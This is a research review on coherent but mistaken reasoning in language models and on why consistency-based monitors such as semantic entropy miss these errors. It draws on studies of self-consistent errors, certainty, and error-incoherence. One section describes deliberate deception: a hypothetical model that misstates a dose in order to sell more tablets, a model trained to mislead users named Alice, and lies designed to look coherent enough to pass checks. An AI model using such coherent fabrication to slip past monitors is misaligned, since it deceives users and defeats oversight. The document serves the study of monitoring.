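# Coherent but mistaken reasoning in language models, and why consistency-based monitors miss it

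## What coherent error is and how monitors look for mistakes

A coherent error is a wrong conclusion that a language model reaches through consistent reasoning, states without marked doubt, and tends to repeat when asked again. Such errors are hard for supervisors to catch because many automatic checks on a model's output look for contradiction, hesitation or changing answers, and a coherent error shows little of these.

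Suppose a pharmacist asks a model how many 60-tablet boxes a patient needs for twelve weeks, at two tablets every other day. The model misreads "every other day" as "every day". It calculates that twelve weeks is 84 days, which requires 168 tablets, or 2.8 boxes, and answers three boxes. The arithmetic is right and each step follows from the one before, but the patient takes tablets on only 42 days and needs 84 tablets, so two boxes are enough. The pharmacist asks the question ten times, and the model answers three boxes each time.

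### Traces, samples and monitors

The lines of working in that example are a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, which is the step-by-step text a model writes before its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* dates the technique to 2022, when researchers found that models did better on simple logic and maths problems if the prompt told them to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained "reasoning models" to write such text unprompted. The model generates a trace word by word, just as it generates the answer, and the trace may not describe the underlying computation, even though it looks like a record of the model's thinking. Written reasoning is unfaithful if it is not the process that produced the answer, whether or not it deceives anyone.

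*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey of how researchers grade traces, distinguishes two faults. A step is ungrounded if it conflicts with the information in the question, and invalid if it does not follow from earlier steps or contains a calculation error. The pharmacy trace has one ungrounded line, and every line after it is valid. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) recommends checking validity mechanically where possible, for example by verifying the arithmetic. Such a check would pass every sum in the pharmacist's ten traces.

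Asking a language model the same question ten times can produce different replies because each token (a word or piece of a word) is drawn at random. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one using those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the draw is. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. Three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at temperature 0.5. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most likely token, but replies can still vary in practice. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes this mainly to server load, which changes how many requests the hardware processes together and therefore the order in which it adds and rounds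 numbers. In reasoning models, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a tiny rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

Repeated sampling therefore shows how the model distributes probability across possible outputs. If a misreading has a 99% chance of appearing in each sample, all ten samples will contain it about 90% of the time (0.99 to the tenth power).

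A monitor is any procedure that checks a model's output or internal state for likely failures. Consistency-based monitors treat disagreement between a model's own outputs as the sign of error. The rationale, which Althoubi (2026) describes and then criticizes in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, is that an uncertain model gives different answers on different samples, so agreement is evidence of correctness. A well-known monitor of this type, from Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, and gives zero when they all mean the same thing.

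Other monitors use only a single trace. Some count hedging, wording that signals doubt ("might", "possibly"), or backtracking, where the model retracts, redoes or abandons an earlier step. For example, *SELFDOUBT* (2026) scores a trace by comparing its hedging words with the words that mark checking. Others use a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property such as truthfulness from the model's internal activations rather than its wording.

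### Scoring a monitor

Most monitors give each answer a suspicion score, and the usual measure of the scores' quality is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen error a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate errors from correct answers perfectly.

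AUROC is the share of pairs, each made up of one error and one correct answer, in which the error has the higher score. A tie counts as half. For example, if three errors score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and four correct answers score 0.7, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, there are twelve pairs. The error at 0.9 outscores all four correct answers, the error at 0.6 outscores three, and the error at 0.2 outscores one. That is eight pairs out of twelve, so the AUROC is 0.67. With more data, it is quicker to rank all the answers together from lowest score to highest, add up the ranks of the errors, and subtract n(n + 1)/2, where n is the number of errors. Here that gives 2 + 5 + 7 − 6 = 8 pairs, as before. *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026) gives this formula, which statisticians call the Mann–Whitney statistic.

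Suppose the error at 0.2 is the pharmacist's three boxes. It scores higher than only one in four correct answers, so its AUROC alone is 0.25, while the other two errors together have an AUROC of 0.875. The pooled AUROC of 0.67 hides the fact that the monitor does well on ordinary errors and worse than chance on the coherent one.

Calibration is a separate property, the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are right. If a model is well calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the simple case of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help a monitor find the wrong 40%. The paper also simulates a more realistic model that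 is well calibrated, is wrong a quarter of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71. To bring its error rate down to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, its operator would have to withhold 52% of the correct ones.

### Three things called consistency

The word "consistency" covers three properties that can occur separately. The steps of one trace can fit together, repeated samples can give the same answer, and the wording can be confident throughout.

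Agreement is the easiest of these to define strictly. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, take the answer a model gives at temperature 0 and draw fifteen more at temperature 0.5. If that first answer is wrong and all sixteen mean the same thing, they call it a self-consistent error. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, vary the prompt instead, and define self-consistency as the probability that two randomly chosen prompt formats yield the same choice. One of their examples concerns a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. Two versions of the Llama 3 model make the same mistake on the benchmark question, and a standard accuracy score treats them alike. When the researchers shuffle the order of the options, one model's choice wanders, while the other picks tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, every time. (The vocabulary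 stretches further still: *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) uses "self-consistency" for invoking a concept the same way in related contexts, and finds that models which do so more tend to be more vulnerable to known mistakes.)

The steps within each trace can follow from one another even when the samples disagree. If the pharmacist's model had misread the schedule in six samples and read it correctly in four, all ten traces would still have followed from their own first lines. Coherence is also related to correctness but doesn't guarantee it. In *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?*, Do, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had experts in mathematics education label every step of model-written solutions for relevance and for coherence, meaning whether the step follows logically from those before it. Among school-maths solutions with at least one invalid step, those whose steps were all relevant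 and coherent reached the correct final answer 52% of the time, against 24% for the rest, though the sample had only about fifty of these flawed solutions.

Samples can also agree when the answer doesn't depend on the written steps. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), researchers replaced a model's written reasoning with a row of dots and asked for the answer again. In 18 of 20 pairings of model and dataset, at most 20% of answers changed. Substituting an argument for the opposite answer could often change the original, so the text had some influence, but an answer could evidently stay the same without steps that supported it. In another experiment, the same researchers steered a small model's internal activations to change its answer. In the resulting trace, the model correctly states that a sports car is older than a jeep and a jeep older than a wagon, then concludes that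 the sports car could be the newest of the three. Milder inconsistencies occur without steering. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) discusses traces in which a model makes an error and later carries on as if it had never happened, so following the written steps literally would not lead to the model's answer.

A model can sound confident when its answers vary between samples, or doubtful when their content is stable. Farquhar and colleagues describe a model that, when asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib, sometimes names the right variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes a wrong one, fluently in both cases. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) report averages that show the opposite mismatch in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*. They had a second model rate how decisive each reasoning step sounded, from 0 to 1, and then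 regenerated steps ten times from the same starting point to see how often the content stayed the same. On a set of multi-step puzzles, the model QwQ-32B averaged 0.54 for decisiveness and 0.81 for stability. A smaller DeepSeek model scored higher for decisiveness (0.83) than for stability (0.73) on competition maths. These figures measure reasoning steps, so they are weaker evidence about final answers.

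It is hard to say which mismatch is more common. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found 90 cases of low stated confidence with high behavioural confidence, and 9 of the reverse, among 831 questions. But the ten-to-one ratio came largely from the choice of cutoff, and the average gap on a continuous scale was close to zero.

A coherent error has all three properties. Tan and colleagues count self-consistent errors, which require only agreement and are the measurable core of the wider idea.

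### Honest and deliberate falsehoods

Everything so far applies whether or not the model was trying to get the answer right. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates inaccuracy from lying by comparing what a model states with what it believes, where "belief" means the answer it gives reliably when nothing in the prompt pushes it to lie. A model is inaccurate when its belief is false, and it lies when it states something that differs from its belief so that someone will accept the statement as true. Inaccuracies and lies can each be coherent or incoherent, which gives four kinds of failure.

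| | Falsehood not deliberate | Falsehood deliberate |
|---|---|---|
| **Output coherent** | Honest coherent error: the model misreads the schedule and answers "three boxes" every time | Coherent strategic fabrication: the model reads the schedule correctly and answers "three boxes" every time, to sell more tablets |
| **Output not coherent** | Scattered or muddled error: the answer changes between samples, or does not follow from the steps | Fabrication that comes apart: the story changes between samples, or the trace gives away the true figure |

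An honest error is a false output that the model gives without aiming to mislead or deliberately holding back a better answer. Strategic fabrication is a false output that the model gives because it serves an aim, while representing it as false or made up. The boundary between the columns is less sharp than the table suggests. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to cause a false belief to bring about some outcome, which excludes both hallucination and known falsehoods without deceptive intent. They discuss a model that other researchers had trained to give wrong answers to any user named Alice. Its answers mislead, but the model may be producing a conditioned response without trying to influence what Alice believes.

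In the top row, the two pharmacy models could write identical text. Both would turn "every other day" into "every day", do the same correct sums and sound equally sure. They differ in whether the model represents the premise as false, and the text may not show this. Farquhar and colleagues similarly list consistent errors learned from bad training data, lies in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning as different mechanisms with a similar "symptom". A good lie is also designed to have the qualities that readers trust. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) looked at deceptive texts that a language model had wrongly judged truthful, and found that the model's most common justifications included an honest tone and "consistency and coherence".

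For this reason, *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) grades a misread option or a miscalculation as an ordinary error unless separate evidence points to an attempt to mislead. That seems the right default for a grader working from text alone, though it will miss careful fabrications. Finding the separate evidence requires tests of intent, which can't be done with the suspect answer alone.

### What counts as a systematic miss

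A monitor systematically misses coherent errors if it detects a smaller share of them than of other errors at the same false-alarm rate (the share of correct answers it wrongly flags). A list of coherent errors that a monitor missed is weak evidence of this, because every monitor misses some errors.

In the seven-answer example, a monitor that raises an alarm at any score above 0.5 flags one of the four correct answers, catches both ordinary errors, and misses the coherent one. Seven answers are too few to establish anything, but the same pattern over hundreds would be a systematic miss. A monitor that caught only a tenth of the errors of each kind would just be weak. The false-alarm rate needs to be held fixed because an operator can always catch more coherent errors by lowering the threshold, but this also flags more correct answers.

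Tan and colleagues use a closely related test. They build two datasets, one whose errors are all self-consistent and one whose errors all vary between samples, and match them in number of errors and number of correct answers. They then compare a detector's AUROC on the two. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including impractical ones that would flag most correct answers, so a gap in AUROC is strong evidence of a systematic miss but not equivalent to one.

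Some monitors measure suspicion by how much a set of samples disagree. By definition, a self-consistent error in those samples scores zero, the lowest possible score. No correct answer can score lower, so the monitor can at best give both the same score, and its AUROC on these errors cannot exceed 0.5. Other monitors never compare samples, such as probes, counts of hedging words, and second models that read the argument. These need to be tested experimentally, because nothing in their design forces them to fail on the same errors.

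## How often language models are consistently wrong

How often models make coherent errors depends on the type of question, the size of the model and the experimenter's rule for when two answers count as the same. On short factual questions, larger models make fewer mistakes overall, but no fewer of the mistakes they repeat every time. On long problems, however, a model's mistakes vary more as its reasoning gets longer, which would make them easier for consistency-based monitors to detect.

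### Short factual questions

Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent errors in nine models: five sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and four of Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 models, from 1 to 70 billion. They used science questions from the SciQ dataset and trivia questions from TriviaQA. An error counted as self-consistent only if all sixteen of a model's answers to a question meant the same thing. The researchers checked this with software that detects whether two answers imply each other. They used Llama 3.1 70B to mark the answers as right or wrong, and its marks differed from those of human annotators on one of the 300 answers they reviewed.

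This definition is strict because it requires the same wrong answer in all fifteen random samples. A wrong answer with a 99% chance of appearing in each sample will appear in all fifteen 86% of the time. With a 90% chance, it will do so only 21% of the time, so it will usually be counted as an inconsistent error.

The low sampling temperature, 0.5, has the opposite effect and raises the number of self-consistent errors. Suppose a model chooses between two one-token answers and gives the wrong one 90% of the time at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, it gives the wrong one 98.8% of the time, and fifteen samples all agree on it 83% of the time. Sampling the same model at temperature 1 would produce far fewer self-consistent errors, so the absolute counts don't mean much. The comparison between model sizes is more informative because it holds the temperature fixed.

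In that comparison, inconsistent errors fell markedly as the models got larger, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. As an invented example, suppose a small model makes 300 inconsistent and 100 self-consistent errors per thousand questions, and a large one makes 100 of each. The large model makes half as many errors, but half of them are self-consistent, compared with a quarter of the small model's. A monitor that looks for disagreement would therefore miss at least half of the large model's errors.

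The total number of consistent errors could stay flat as models grow even if many of the errors change. Larger models might fix some consistent errors but begin to repeat a single wrong answer on questions where smaller models' wrong answers varied. Counts alone don't show this, or whether all models share the same misconceptions. Tan and colleagues compared two models and found that their consistent errors were mostly different. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

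Results from weaker models on easier questions may not hold for stronger models on harder ones. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong option, both tended to choose it repeatedly, with average agreement scores of about 0.85 and 0.78. However, there were only twelve shared wrong answers, and the overlap was not statistically significant.

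### Errors on questions the model can answer

A model can repeat a wrong answer because it never learned the right one, but it can also do so despite having learned it. Tan and colleagues' count includes both kinds of error. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) isolated the errors models make despite knowing the answer, and Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) extended the method in *HACK*.

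*HACK* tests whether a model knows an answer by showing it three solved examples and then asking the question six times, once at temperature 0 and five times at temperature 0.5. The model counts as knowing the answer if all six responses match the reference answer exactly, and as not knowing it if none do. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B got about two thirds of the questions right every time and 29–32% wrong every time. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, they got 31–35% right every time and 60–64% wrong every time.

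Fewer than 6% of questions fell in between, so these models rarely gave both right and wrong answers to the same question. Not every question in the "never right" group shows a self-consistent error, since the six wrong answers can all be different. Still, a monitor that relied on the right answer sometimes appearing among the wrong ones would usually not have found it.

Simhi and colleagues then took the questions that each model knew and asked them again with different prompts. One prompt, full of deliberate typos, describes two students, Alice and Bob, and has Bob, the weaker student, answer questions in a test he only needs to pass. Others told the model to be accurate. The models answered between 4% and 14% of the known questions incorrectly, depending on the model, dataset and prompt. For example, Llama normally names the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but it names the arctic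 fox when told to be "truthful and meticulously accurate". The new prompts also contained one solved example instead of three, so the changed instructions may not be the only cause of the errors.

Finally, the researchers measured how certain the model was of each wrong answer, using the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy. Sorting the errors by the model's knowledge and certainty gives a grid of four kinds, labeled with the researchers' names for them.

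| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| **Model knows the answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Model does not know the answer** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Simhi and colleagues set the cutoff for high certainty where it best separated wrong answers from right ones, by minimising the number of certain errors plus the number of uncertain correct answers. They used equal numbers of wrong and right answers, because the natural mix, in which errors are rare, lowered the cutoff and so counted more errors as certain. Even with the higher cutoff, 9% to 43% of the errors that models made despite knowing the right answer were high-certainty.

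Much of that range comes from the choice of measure. For Mistral on Natural Questions, the figure is 40% by first-token probability and 20% by semantic entropy. First-token probability is a crude measure because a right and a wrong answer can begin with the same token.

The percentages are also shares of a fairly small number of errors. Of the Natural Questions items Mistral could answer, it got about 9% wrong under ordinary-sounding prompts. It made 40% of those errors with high certainty, so its high-certainty error rate on these questions was under 4%. The same calculation for TriviaQA gives just under 1%. Both results are approximate because the two rates being multiplied come from overlapping, not identical, sets of prompts.

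Most coherent errors are probably in the bottom row of the grid. A model that has learned a false fact, or that always fills a gap with the same plausible name, would give an uninformed guess with high certainty. Both papers exclude such errors by design, so 9–43% is not a rate for errors in general.

#### Testing the grid

Six right answers might reflect something shallower than knowledge, so Simhi and colleagues checked the rows of the grid with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's internal activations while it runs. They separately averaged the activations that accompany wrong answers (H) and right answers (F), then replaced each activation E with E + α(F − H), where α sets the strength. Steering adds no outside facts, so it should correct an error only if the model already encodes the answer.

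On TriviaQA, it corrected 13–21% of the errors on known questions and 5–7% of the errors on unknown ones. The gap appeared in all three models and under all four types of prompt, which is good evidence that the six-answer test separates two groups. It is weaker evidence about any single question, because around four in five errors in the "known" group stayed wrong. The experiment doesn't test the certainty columns.

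Researchers tested whether high-certainty errors were just noise, since a few errors will look certain by chance if certainty and error are only loosely related. They compared the high-certainty errors under different prompts and measured the overlap, meaning the questions common to both sets as a share of the questions in either. For Llama on Natural Questions, with certainty measured by first-token probability, the overlap was 26%, against 5% for randomly chosen errors. For Mistral it was 41% against 14%. High-certainty errors therefore recur more than other errors when the prompt changes, but most don't recur every time, so rewording the question would expose some errors that resampling misses.

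Neither further training nor larger size removed the problem. In Simhi and colleagues' earlier experiments, about 20% of the basic Mistral model's errors despite knowledge had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the version trained to follow instructions, which is closer to what the public uses, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Gemma 2 27B was as certain of its errors as the 9B version or slightly more certain. That fits the trend Tan and colleagues found, though one pair of models is weak evidence.

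Consistency may be more useful for comparing models than for deciding which of a model's answers to distrust. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* found a link between consistency and known mistakes across 440 pairs of a model and a medical concept. The link held between models with similar medical benchmark scores, but within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would be.

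### Longer problems

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, reached a conclusion that is more encouraging for consistency-based monitors. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, and they approached the question by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how far individual answers stray from that average. Statisticians usually estimate both by training a model many times. Hägele and colleagues instead kept each model fixed and asked it every question at least 30 times. On the multiple-choice tests, they used ten different sets of solved examples in the prompt and drew three samples with each, so some of the variance they measured comes from changes to the prompt.

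The main measure, error-incoherence, is the total variance over a set of questions divided by the total error. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same errors every time, to 1, where all of the error comes from variation around the model's average answer.

The models were Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included GPQA, the general-knowledge test MMLU, questionnaires about AI safety, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and automated tests check the result. For SWE-bench, the researchers recorded which tests each attempt passed and measured bias and variance relative to passing every test.

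Error-incoherence rose with the average length of the model's reasoning on a question, for every type of task. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. Splitting each GPQA question's samples at their median length controls for difficulty, and the longer half was still substantially more scattered than the shorter half, although accuracy was similar. Splitting SWE-bench attempts by number of actions gave the same pattern.

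The LessWrong post *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer options than a short one, whichever model writes it. If so, the experiment mostly measures a property of the questions, not the models. This matters for predictions about future AI, but less for monitoring. If answers with long traces disagree more often, for whatever reason, resampling will catch more of the errors among them.

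Consistent errors can become more common even as the ratio rises. On GPQA, bias and variance both grew with reasoning length, but variance grew faster. Resampling should therefore catch a larger share of the errors on the questions that take longest. But those questions also produce more errors, so resampling may still miss more in total than it does on easy questions.

When a system already takes a vote over several answers, its remaining errors are mostly consistent ones, because voting removes most of the disagreement. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each GPQA question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. If bias² is 0.1 and variance is 0.3, variance makes up 75% of the error. Averaging sixteen answers cuts the variance to about 0.02, which is about 16% of the remaining error.

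The effect of model size was less clear than that of reasoning length. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less scattered on easy MMLU questions and more scattered on the hardest ones, though the researchers describe the second trend as noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern on MMLU, but larger Llama 3 models' errors were not more scattered on the hardest questions.

### The dispute over the ratio

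Soon after the paper appeared, RobertM (2026) criticized its claims about size in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objecting that the ratio does not account for how many errors a model makes. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as highly incoherent despite being almost perfect, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as coherent. A co-author of the paper replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name.

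In an appendix to *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) made the more technical objection that when a model's most common answer is right, the formula counts practically all of the model's error as variance, however rarely the model is wrong.

To see how this happens, suppose the model answers the pharmacist's question ten times, choosing between two boxes (right) and three boxes (wrong). The error of a sample is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer. In the size comparisons, each sample gives probability 1 to the chosen answer and 0 to the other. Since the logarithm of 0 is infinite, the software replaces 0 with 10⁻¹², whose logarithm is about −27.6. A right answer therefore has an error of 0, and a wrong one has an error of about 27.6.

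If nine samples are right, the average error is 2.8. To find the model's average answer, the formula averages the logarithms of each option's probability, which gives −2.8 for two boxes and −24.9 for three, then converts them back into probabilities. Two boxes comes out about four billion times more likely than three, so the average answer is almost exactly right, the bias is almost zero, and nearly all of the error counts as variance. If nine samples are wrong, the average answer is three boxes, and most of the error counts as bias.

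| Right answers out of ten | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 2.8 | 0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 24.9 | 22.1 | 2.8 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 27.6 | 27.6 | 0 | 0 |

The models in the top and middle rows are equally steady, since each departs from its usual answer once in ten times. Yet the top one gets the highest possible incoherence score, while the middle one gets 0.11. Graham and colleagues ran similar invented cases through the original code. A model that split its nine answers evenly among the right option and two wrong ones scored 0.94, lower than the 1 given to a model that was right eight times out of nine.

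Hägele and colleagues report similar results with a different formula, the Brier score, which uses squared differences in place of logarithms. But that doesn't escape the objection. On a question with two options, if a share p of the answers is right, the Brier error is 2(1 − p), the squared bias is 2(1 − p)² and the variance is 2p(1 − p). Dividing variance by error leaves p. In this simple case, the "incoherence" of a model's errors is just its accuracy. (With four options, as on MMLU, the link is looser.)

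Summing over many questions can make the score rise with model size. For example, a small model might get four questions wrong every time and two others right in seven samples out of ten. Its score is 0.6 ÷ 4.6, or 0.13. A larger model might get three of those four right every time, still always miss the fourth, and get the other two right in eight samples out of ten. Its score is 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or 0.29. The larger model changes its answer less often, but its score is more than twice as high.

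Something like this seems to have happened in the real data. Graham and colleagues re-measured the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 results on the hardest fifth of MMLU in four other ways: the entropy of the answers, how often two samples disagree, how often a sample differs from the model's most common answer, and how often the model misses a question it usually gets right. All four measures fell from the smallest model to the largest in every family, on GPQA as well as MMLU.

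They are right that the ratio is a poor measure of how steady a model is, which is what most readers would take "incoherence" to mean. It is still useful for monitoring because it helps show whether fresh samples will contradict a given error. They nearly always will if the model gets the question right nine times in ten, but seldom will if it gets the question wrong nine times in ten. A higher ratio can therefore mean that resampling could detect a larger share of the remaining errors, even as the model becomes steadier overall. The two analyses are compatible on hard questions, where larger models make fewer errors of both kinds and the consistent errors decline faster.

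The objection is also weaker against the finding about reasoning length. The ratio rises as reasoning lengthens, whereas it would tend to fall if it simply followed accuracy, because models are less accurate on questions that take them longer. Accuracy also barely differed between the two halves in the comparison within each question.

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a *Hot Mess* co-author, made a similar distinction in a reply to RobertM, calling the effect of length "extremely robust" and that of size "complex". Sohl-Dickstein added that error-incoherence rose with intelligence in two of three settings. However, one of those two was a survey in which a handful of people ranked animals, organisations, famous humans and AI models, and the other used tiny models trained to imitate an optimisation algorithm. The third setting, in which language models answered benchmark questions, gave mixed results.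 This exchange came before Graham and colleagues' paper, which the *Hot Mess* authors do not appear to have answered.

### Recall, long problems and newer models

In most of the evidence on short factual recall, errors become more consistent as models get larger. Tan and colleagues found that self-consistent errors make up a greater share of mistakes in larger models, and *The Hot Mess of AI* reports the same shift on easy MMLU questions. Monitors that compare samples should do worst on this kind of task.

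Consistency-based monitors have more disagreement to detect on long problems, where a model can go wrong at many points and may not go wrong at the same one each time. But the studies measure slightly different things. Tan and colleagues required all sixteen answers to agree and let the model answer freely. Hägele and colleagues used averages and mostly gave the model a few options to choose from. Nobody seems to have applied the all-sixteen test to problems that take thousands of words of reasoning, so the number of fully repeatable errors on them is unknown. A misreading in the first line, like the pharmacist's "every day", could still lead to the same wrong answer every time.

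Most of the models in these studies are small or date from 2024 and 2025. The best recent evidence comes from Graham and colleagues' main experiment, which covered sixteen OpenAI and Anthropic models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. They asked each model 175 short questions, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and sampled twenty answers to each. Claude Opus 4.8, one of the sixteen, sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Depending on the model, all twenty answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions.

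In a smaller test, the researchers worded each of twenty factual questions in three ways, with variations that praised or blamed the model. One question was whether goldfish have three-second memories. Each of the sixteen models kept to one position in all sixty answers to a question for at least 17 of the 20 questions. The method can detect disagreement, since a version of GPT-4.1 further trained on insecure code did not keep to one position on any of the twenty.

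These figures probably overstate how consistent the models are in everyday use. Graham and colleagues picked clear questions that had high stakes or an obvious answer, and ran the models with little or no extended reasoning. They also measured agreement without checking whether the answers were true. On questions like these, a monitor that compares samples would usually find no disagreement, even if the shared answer were wrong.

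## How one wrong step becomes a coherent chain

A coherent error can start with one wrong idea. The model writes the idea down early, builds on it, and then produces steps that support it, sometimes despite contrary evidence in its context. Researchers have studied each part, but mostly in different models and on different tasks, so the evidence for the parts is stronger than for the whole sequence.

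### Where the wrong idea comes from

False statements in training data do more harm when they agree with one another. In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models on questions about invented entities so that prior knowledge could not affect the answers. They varied the share of training answers that were false and how much the false answers agreed. They called an error a "delusion" if the model's confidence in it was higher than its average confidence in correct answers.

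More false answers led to more delusions and lower accuracy, and both effects were stronger when the false answers agreed. When the false answers were scattered, the researchers report both that delusions rose more slowly and that they fell. To see why agreement matters, suppose that 60% of the training statements about an invented animal's diet are false, and that a model reproduces the proportions in its data. If all the false statements name the same food, that food is the model's most likely answer. If they name ten foods equally often, each has a probability of 6%, and the true answer is the most likely at 40%.

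Delusions also appeared when the training data contained no false answers. For each delusion, the data contained an average of 27 similar questions whose answer was the one the model had wrongly given. Xu and colleagues removed the most similar of these questions and retrained the model. Delusions fell from 0.7% to 0.1% of all answers, while the overall error rate fell from 6.8% to 3.8%. Most of the errors that disappeared were therefore ordinary ones, but delusions fell by a larger proportion.

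More generally, true statements can mislead a model if they contain a pattern that doesn't always hold. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people and linked their surnames to attributes such as birthplace. They varied how often the surname determined the attribute, a setting they called ρ. As ρ rose, small models trained on these profiles gave more confident wrong answers that fitted the surname. They also trained the models to say "I don't know" about unfamiliar people, but this worked less well when ρ was high. Models with a billion parameters did no better than models with 100 million.

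Wang and colleagues looked for the same effect in GPT-5 and other large models, using short factual questions. They couldn't measure ρ directly, so they counted how often the names in a question and in the model's answer appeared in the same Wikipedia articles. When the names appeared together more often, ten sampled answers agreed more often and the model rated its own confidence higher. This is partly justified, because right answers also tend to share articles with their questions, but a familiar association raises confidence in wrong answers too.

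#### Why models guess

These experiments help explain which wrong answer a model gives, but not why it answers when it could say it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that the first stage of training makes some errors unavoidable and that later stages reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues (2026) have since published the argument in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

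The first half of the argument compares writing true statements with recognising them. A language model assigns a probability to every statement, so anyone can turn it into a classifier by accepting the statements to which it gives more than some threshold probability. Kalai and colleagues imagine testing this classifier on an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. They prove that

generation error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

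where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how poorly calibrated the model is at the threshold. For birthdays, the middle term is small because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one. The usual training objective also keeps δ small. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore often generate false ones.

When facts follow no pattern, a model's error rate should be at least about as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The facts seen only once indicate how many others the data missed altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then be a poor match for the text it was trained to imitate.

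Later training could teach the model to abstain, but most tests discourage it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for abstaining and one gives partial credit. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering with 80% confidence has an expected score of −1 (0.8 − 0.2 × 9), and answering with 95% confidence has an expected score of 0.5.

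This argument explains confident guessing better than it explains repeated errors. In Kalai and colleagues' own example, a model asked three times for Kalai's birthday answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, but a monitor that compared them would have detected the inconsistency. When a fact follows no pattern, no wrong answer is much more likely than another, so guesses should vary. A self-consistent error seems to need both a tendency to guess and something that favours one wrong answer, such as a repeated falsehood or a misleading surname.

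The pharmacist's model had the right information in its prompt but misread it. A similar association could have caused the error, since "every day" is presumably much more common in dosage instructions than "every other day".

### How the model commits to it

A language model computes the probability of each new token from all the text before it, including its own. If a trace R has steps r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, its probability given the question Q is

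P(R | Q) = P(r₁ | Q) × P(r₂ | Q, r₁) × P(r₃ | Q, r₁, r₂) × …

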